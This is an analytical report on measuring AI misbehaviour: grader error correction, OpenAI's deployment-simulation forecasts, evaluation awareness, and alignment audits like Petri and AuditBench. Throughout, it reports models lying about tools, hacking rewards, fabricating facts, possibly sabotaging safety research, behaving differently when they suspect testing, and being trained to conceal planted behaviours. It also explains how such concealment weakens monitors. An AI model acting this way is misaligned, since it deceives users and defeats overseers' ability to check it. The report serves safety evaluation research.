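| Rogan-Gladen | 8.7% | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 9.0% | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 9.4% | ±2.2 points |

The grader alone has by far the smallest margin, but that margin does not account for the grader's errors. With 400 labels, the weighted method is about as precise as 700 labels would be without a grader. This is useful, but the airline still needs people to do a lot of reading.

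The Rogan-Gladen correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and the correction did not beat the human labels for any of them. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to help. Their condition for the correction to help implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half of the answers fail, and about 93% when 10% fail. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples if the labelled items are a random subset.

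### Error rates taken from another model or population

An important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can still work when the failure rate changes. Suppose the airline's failure rate rises to 30% after a software change, and the grader still recognises failures and good conversations as accurately as before. The grader now flags 27.5% of conversations, which the correction adjusts to 30%. Subtracting the old three-point difference would give 24.5%. Prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample after such a change, because it assumes that the average difference between human and grader judgements is the same in both samples.

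However, Rogan-Gladen assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. A grader might catch a refund that is far too large but miss one that is slightly too large, so its sensitivity would fall if the agent's mistakes became subtler. Its errors may also depend on which model wrote the answer, as the favouritism results suggest. Lee and colleagues propose measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but this leaves fewer labels for each group.

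*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. It compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader; positive numbers favour Gemma.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
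|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered (weighted), separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made an already inaccurate estimate much worse, and its interval did not reflect the added error. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a number this small magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Prediction-powered inference did identify the better model, but its interval still excluded the true lead.

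Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, with intervals, and checking whether the grader is equally good on both models. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not the one in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in grader quality included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Customers therefore need some labels of their own to correct scores for their own models, even when the vendor publishes the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

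Changing the grader takes less work, because the customer can run the new version on the conversations that people have already labelled and recalculate its error rates. No one has to label more. Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled conversations to still be a random sample of the current agent's conversations.

### When the human labels are wrong

Both methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements, and leave other cases to future work. Disagreement is common, however. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two researchers agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.482. Im's two labellers agreed even less on whether an airline agent had followed the policy.

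Small labelling errors can change the correction a lot. Suppose that 40 of 400 conversations really failed, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A strict labeller finds all 40 but also marks 20 good conversations as failures. The grader flags 32 of the real failures and, by chance, one of the other 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 33 out of 60, or 55%. Its specificity still appears to be 95%. An observed failure rate of 12% is then corrected to 0.07 / 0.50, or 14%, when the correct labels would have given 9.3%. The labeller was wrong about only 5% of the conversations, but the correction raises the failure rate when it should lower it. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it estimates the rate at which this labeller would find failures.

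The example assumes that the labeller and the grader make unrelated mistakes. If a polite ending leads both to pass a conversation in which the agent broke the policy, the grader will look more sensitive than it is. Neither correction can recover these missed failures, and high agreement between people and the grader would make the result seem more trustworthy.

Dropping the items on which people disagree would make the grader's error rates look too good, since those items are probably the harder ones, and the remaining items would no longer be a random sample. A third labeller can settle cases where somebody misread the policy, but not cases where the policy is unclear. An airline could instead calculate the corrected failure rate separately from each person's labels. If one set gives 8% and the other 14%, and the airline would accept an agent that fails 15% of the time, the disagreement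 doesn't affect the decision. If its limit is 10%, it first has to decide what counts as a failure, which more grading can't settle.

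## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour after release

Even a well-corrected grader only measures how often a system failed in past conversations. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will misbehave in future ones. OpenAI forecasts this with a method called deployment simulation, and in June 2026 it published forecasts for one of its models alongside the rates it measured after release. Outsiders have to take much of the result on trust because OpenAI made the forecasts, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes, whereas hospitals could test Epic's sepsis score on their own patients.

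### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
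3. Run an automated audit on the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list of tracked behaviours, freeze the grader's instructions for each one, and count. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After the release, run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

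The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI's older tests for disallowed content, called Challenging Prompts, also use past conversations, but only ones in which earlier models misbehaved. They are useful for stress-testing a model but don't directly measure how often it will misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the prompts on hate, for example, while the graders flagged hate in only 0.039% of its replies to real users.

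The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20 categories. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out.

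The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are "outcome-blinded", but those behind the main results were made after the model's release. The team first registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

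### Predicting the direction of change

The best-known result is about predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Nine categories of disallowed content have forecasts from both the simulation and the Challenging Prompts. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

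The Decoder reported in its key points that the simulation predicted error trends in GPT-5 models 92% of the time. A forum summary with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes both percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4.

Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the tests predicted no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change, but harder prompts might fix that. Without those three cases, OpenAI's forecasts were right nine times out of ten and the older tests seven. When smaller changes are counted too, the forecasts were right 20 times out of 27 and the older tests 16. Before a release, readers of a forecast also can't know which categories will change by a factor of 1.5.

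### Predicting the rate

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. The last column gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Realised | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
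| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across all 20 categories and three releases. On this scale, forecasting 2 instead of 4 is as large an error as forecasting 200 instead of 400. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which for a real rate of 10 means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

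On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, OpenAI's forecasts were about as accurate as simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. The correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues compared the two formally with a loss that measures how surprising the outcome is under each forecast. If the graders flag *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, then

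loss = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had the lower (better) loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the study found no support for the claim that it beats "same as last time" overall (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determine this average. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these two differences almost exactly cancel out. In April's registered version, the average favoured the simulation because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Even then, the difference was well within what chance could produce.

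The simulation did better than the older tests, with a lower loss in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To turn the Challenging Prompts into rates, the researchers had to fit a line for each category through only three earlier models. They corrected a mistake in those rates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. Using the forecasts made before the release, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

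The simulation had a smaller error than the "same as last time" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is expected, because a forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates barely move and is certain to fail when they move a lot. The simulation would therefore be most useful for warning of large changes, but on the published figures it isn't yet very dependable for that. The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's measured rates in eight categories. The rates moved in the predicted direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in three.

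### The calculator-hacking miss

One of those three was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

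Such an error can arise either because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed by the time the new model comes out. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Any gap between the rate in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the environment, while any gap between the replay and the original forecast must come from the change in conversations.

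Suppose the real rate is 40, the replay on the new conversations gives 20, and the replay on the old ones gave 10. Each source of error contributes a factor of two, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of four. If the replay on the old conversations had given 40, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched the real rate. An accurate forecast can therefore contain two errors that may not cancel next time.

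For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The simulation must therefore have underestimated calculator hacking at least eightfold, even on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be better.

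Forecast errors caused by changes in traffic may be harder to fix. The rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Sampling only the most recent conversations might help.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered it before that release. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have noticed one. (A later section covers what testers can conclude about events they have never seen.)

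### Coding agents and simulated tools

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which may call hundreds of tools to read files, change code or send requests. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wants to forecast. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

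The researchers tested realism by showing a third model, the judge, the real session and the simulated one and asking which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the tool simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the sessions apart. The researchers had tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a differently built judge might be better at identifying the real session. In two later OpenAI tests with newer models, the rates were 42% and 42.6%.

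### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may show in the model's stated reasoning or in its ability to tell tests from real use. It weakens ordinary tests, whose results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. A model that leaves a planted password alone because it suspects a trap may still use a real one. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

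Replayed conversations come from real users, so they should make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether a conversation came from a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

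| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Older alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% or more |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 62% to 76% |

The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. But the gap in all three rows is so large that replayed conversations are clearly less recognisable than the older tests.

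The simulations may still be easier to recognise as tests in actual forecasts than in this comparison. The researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the earlier replies come from a different model, which could reveal the test. A low rate of awareness can also be a sign of poor realism. Replying to a reader's question under the forum summary, a commenter says that tool errors prompt models to mention being tested, and suggests that this is why awareness was lower in simulation than in real use when no tool simulator was involved.

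The newest results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are less reassuring. In a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so the higher rate may only mean that Astra mentions tests more often than other models do. OpenAI considers the 42.6% result from the realism test more informative, and also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use.

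Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% without the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested. This is some evidence that awareness of being tested didn't cause the improvement, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

Outside testers found much more awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so common and it had only three days to test, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets but often considered that they might be simulated,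 so the Institute doesn't yet know how far the attacks predict real behaviour.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can compare the forecasts with the versions registered on the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, and redo much of the arithmetic from the published tables. Williams and colleagues also disclosed their mistakes, including one that had favoured their method. Neither these checks nor the disclosures show whether the reported rates of misbehaviour after release are correct.

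The same graders score the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two doesn't reveal errors that the graders make in both. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 replies are harassment, and the grader catches 80% of them and leaves 99.99% of harmless replies unflagged. It will flag 16 real cases and about 10 harmless replies, for a total of about 26 per 100,000. If nothing changes after the release, it will flag 26 again, and the forecast will look perfect even though more than a third of the flags are false. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but it acknowledges that the one for fabricated facts has lower precision.

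For the deception categories, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning. It counts a claim as a fabricated fact, for instance, only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A model that fabricated just as much but wrote less about it in its reasoning would get both a lower forecast and a lower realised rate, so comparing the two would appear to confirm an improvement that hadn't happened.

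The conversations are private, so outsiders can't rerun the study. They also represent only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products. An airline whose customer service agent uses the model through the API, with its own instructions and booking tools, would find no conversations like its own in the sample.

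An independent auditor with access to the data could use human labels to correct the rates, as with any other language-model grader, but most of the tracked behaviours are so rare that labellers would have to read a lot of data.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can make their own forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Researchers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

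Most outsiders can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error on the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

The averages make forecasts from WildChat look more precise than they are. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of 1 or 100. Such forecasts can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but can't show whether a problem has doubled. In the six categories most related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats without tools.

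Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, on the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". A second judge produced almost the same order, but it was also from OpenAI, so the result doesn't rule out bias towards the company's models. The results for other developers' models also haven't been checked against real outcomes. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other developers' models. Other developers could test this by running the same comparison on their own private traffic.

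### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These comparisons use simulations of both models, which should cancel some of the errors that affect both equally. OpenAI did not correct for making many comparisons, and its threshold would flag up to one in ten categories as changed even if nothing had changed.

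The card also gives a median error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI measured these errors by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, not by checking past forecasts, so they cover errors in the simulated environment but not changes in what users ask.

The forecasts OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 would have been a better test, but OpenAI had since changed its pipeline so much that it considered a fair comparison with the actual rates infeasible. It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future system cards. In a rougher check on coding agents inside the company, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use showed increases of similar size.

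A developer that improves its tools quickly will keep running into this problem. Keeping a working copy of the old graders would probably solve much of it, since the fifth step mainly requires running them again on the new model's conversations. The problem is harder if a forecast of misbehaviour leads the developer to retrain the model before release. Nobody can then learn whether the forecast was right, because the version it described never reaches users.

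## Automated alignment audits tested on planted behaviours

An auditing agent is a language model that invents situations to probe another model for misbehaviour. This is useful to outsiders, few of whom have a developer's private conversations to replay. It also lets developers test situations that haven't come up yet, such as a model helping to train its own replacement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an auditing agent called Petri in October 2025.

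### How Petri and Bloom work

Petri uses three language models. The target is the model under test, the auditor sets up a situation and talks to the target, and the judge scores the transcript. The user starts with a "seed instruction", a short description of what to test. An airline might write that the booking system returns an error when the target tries to issue a refund, and that an impatient passenger then asks whether the money is on its way. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the passenger and makes up the error message. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

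The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions and gives reasons that cite particular messages. The tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions.

Petri covers many behaviours at once, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often and how severely a single behaviour occurs. The user describes the behaviour, and a language model writes the scenarios and a scoring rubric. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's auditor and judge and includes over 20 ready-to-use behaviours.

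Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, so that the rest of the industry would see Petri's results as neutral and credible. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move on 8 May. Petri 3.0 came out at the same time, and Meridian Labs lists changes up to version 3.0.9. The handover reduces the conflict of interest, but the tool is still based on Anthropic's work, so an airline choosing between Claude and a competitor may want to write some scenarios of its own.

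The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the most prominent outside user of Petri. It confirms that it built its own testing software on top of Petri, and its Red Team now works on Petri with Meridian Labs. UK AISI has since used its methods on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Other researchers have also adapted Petri, for example in *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri*, which lets it test several agents at once.

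### Why deception has no record of outcomes

An airline learns of some wrong refunds from passengers' complaints, but a passenger who believes a lie has no reason to complain. OpenAI used its own graders to measure rates of deception in real use, so those rates aren't an independent record. There may be no real cases of sabotage of safety research to record.

UK AISI tested GPT-5 and three Claude models by having each play a research assistant inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each task, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself, gave the assistant ways to do the work badly on purpose. A language-model grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged conversations and judged all of those to be false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable justification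 for a poor choice.

Because the researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage, they found it difficult to tune the grader and couldn't calculate its sensitivity. The results are some evidence that these models don't sabotage research, but the tests might have missed it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Researchers can get around this by creating true cases. They train a model to have a particular bad behaviour and hide it, then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. Whether the auditor identifies the behaviour is a proxy outcome, like the expert verdicts on software patches, but here the researchers know the right answer because they planted the behaviour.

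### From the auditing game to AuditBench

In a 2025 Anthropic test of human auditors, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what the developer wanted. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that an audit can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies, which is the most access many outsiders have, couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

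AuditBench uses an auditing agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it. One of the resulting models flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

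The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The rest learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. In both cases, they told the finished model that it was PRISM-4.

At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to conceal it. One used examples of answers that revealed nothing. The other also penalised confessions, and it worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

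The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| Extra tool | Audits that identified the behaviour |
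|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the target's reply. All three can make a model reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. They helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

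Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. It made the audits worse because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The table therefore shows the agent's sensitivity but can't show how often it would flag a harmless model. Such a false positive could lead a customer to reject a good model.

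### Was Petri's result a fair one?

Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate, but the experiment didn't test Petri directly. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's first version with 106 built-in scenarios and let the agent read the 50 transcripts that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. The transcripts helped with some behaviours, such as giving in to users' mistakes, where the agent identified the models in 41 of 64 audits with transcripts and 17 without. But it identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 audits with transcripts, compared with 60 without.

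Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the built-in scenarios mostly offer chances for high-stakes sabotage and aren't meant to cover every possible fault. This is a good reason not to apply the 30.9% to Petri 3.0, or to Petri with well-chosen scenarios. The explanation is less reassuring for an outsider looking for a fault nobody has thought of, because they can't know which scenarios to choose.

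### Repeating an audit

Some behaviours are much harder to find than others, so the average success rate of 35.5% overstates how much repeating an audit would help with the hard ones. At the average rate, four independent audits would find a behaviour 83% of the time (1 − 0.645^4). But the agent without extra tools identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits, and at that rate four audits would find it about 23% of the time (1 − (15/16)^4). For a behaviour like this, changing the tool is more useful than repeating the same audit. Text completion and prefilling, with a helper, each identified the bias in 15 of 16 audits.

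A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, seemed useful on the same model, where it raised the success rate from one in 16 to eight in 16. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the improvement might be smaller on a model they hadn't worked with.

### Results across kinds of planted model

The results carried over poorly from one kind of planted model to another. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had not been penalised for confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had been penalised for confessing. Nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate on the hardest group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

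The study's five tools that read or change a model's internal activity followed the same pattern. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the penalty.

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool fits the format of the documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own bad behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a plain text. If so, the tool is partly detecting how the researchers planted the behaviour, and a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

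Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores agreed strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. These results support using Bloom to measure a behaviour the user can name. They provide little evidence that it can find unknown behaviours, because the user has to describe the behaviour before the test begins.

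UK AISI has also planted the beginning of a behaviour in a conversation instead of training it into a model. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models a record in which the assistant had already started to sabotage a project, and tested whether they would continue. This needs no special training, so testers can use it on the model a developer intends to release. But a model might continue sabotage that it would never start itself, or stop in this test and still sabotage in a different situation.

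### From planted faults to unknown ones

AuditBench gives detection rates of 86.6% for some planted models and 22.2% for others, but it can't show which planted models a new model resembles. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden behaviour, and one audit finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms and would detect a real behaviour 86.6% of the time, the chance falls to (0.10 × 0.134) / (0.10 × 0.134 + 0.90), or about 1.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

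Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training. The researchers trained each one in directly, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. The agent also knew that there was a behaviour to find, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether to keep looking. The researchers thought of all 14 behaviours themselves, so the list can't include misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

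Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. The researchers trained these models specifically not to confess, while a model that picked up a bad behaviour by accident may admit it or show it constantly. Some planted behaviours are also very narrow, such as favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. The detection rates probably overstate how often audits would catch a capable model that is deliberately hiding something and understate how often they would catch an ordinary bad behaviour. Nobody has tested either guess, because that would require a collection of naturally occurring cases.

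Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of models with planted behaviours because nobody knows which kind is most realistic, and they don't claim that their detection rates apply to future models. They also defend the benchmark as a repeatable way to compare tools, and expect more capable agents to use those tools better. This defence is reasonable, but how the tools compare depends on the kind of model. A customer who chose text completion because of its 58% would gain a lot on models trained on documents and almost nothing on the hardest group.

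The benchmark gives stronger evidence when a tool fails than when it passes. If an auditor can't find a simple planted behaviour, even when given suitable scenarios, its report that a new model has no problems is weak evidence. The researchers have released the models and the code, so third parties can run this check on their own auditors.

### What a third party can adjust

Two customers who say they ran Petri may have run quite different tests, because users can write their own scenarios and rubrics, choose the auditor and the judge, and add instructions for the judge. They can also turn on a filter, off by default in Petri 3.0, that rejects unrealistic messages from the auditor. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the standing instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

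The choice of scenarios affects the scores most directly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out a behaviour. The mix of scenarios can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model A deceives the user in 10% of scenarios about failed tasks and 2% of scenarios about bad news, while model B does so in 4% and 6%. With equal numbers of each, A's overall rate is 6% and B's is 5%. If only a quarter of the scenarios are about failed tasks, A's rate is 4% and B's is 5.5%.

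Making scenarios more realistic can also change what they measure. Anthropic's realism changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and among more routine material. A customer who compared the old and new scores could easily mistake the drop in drastic actions for better behaviour.

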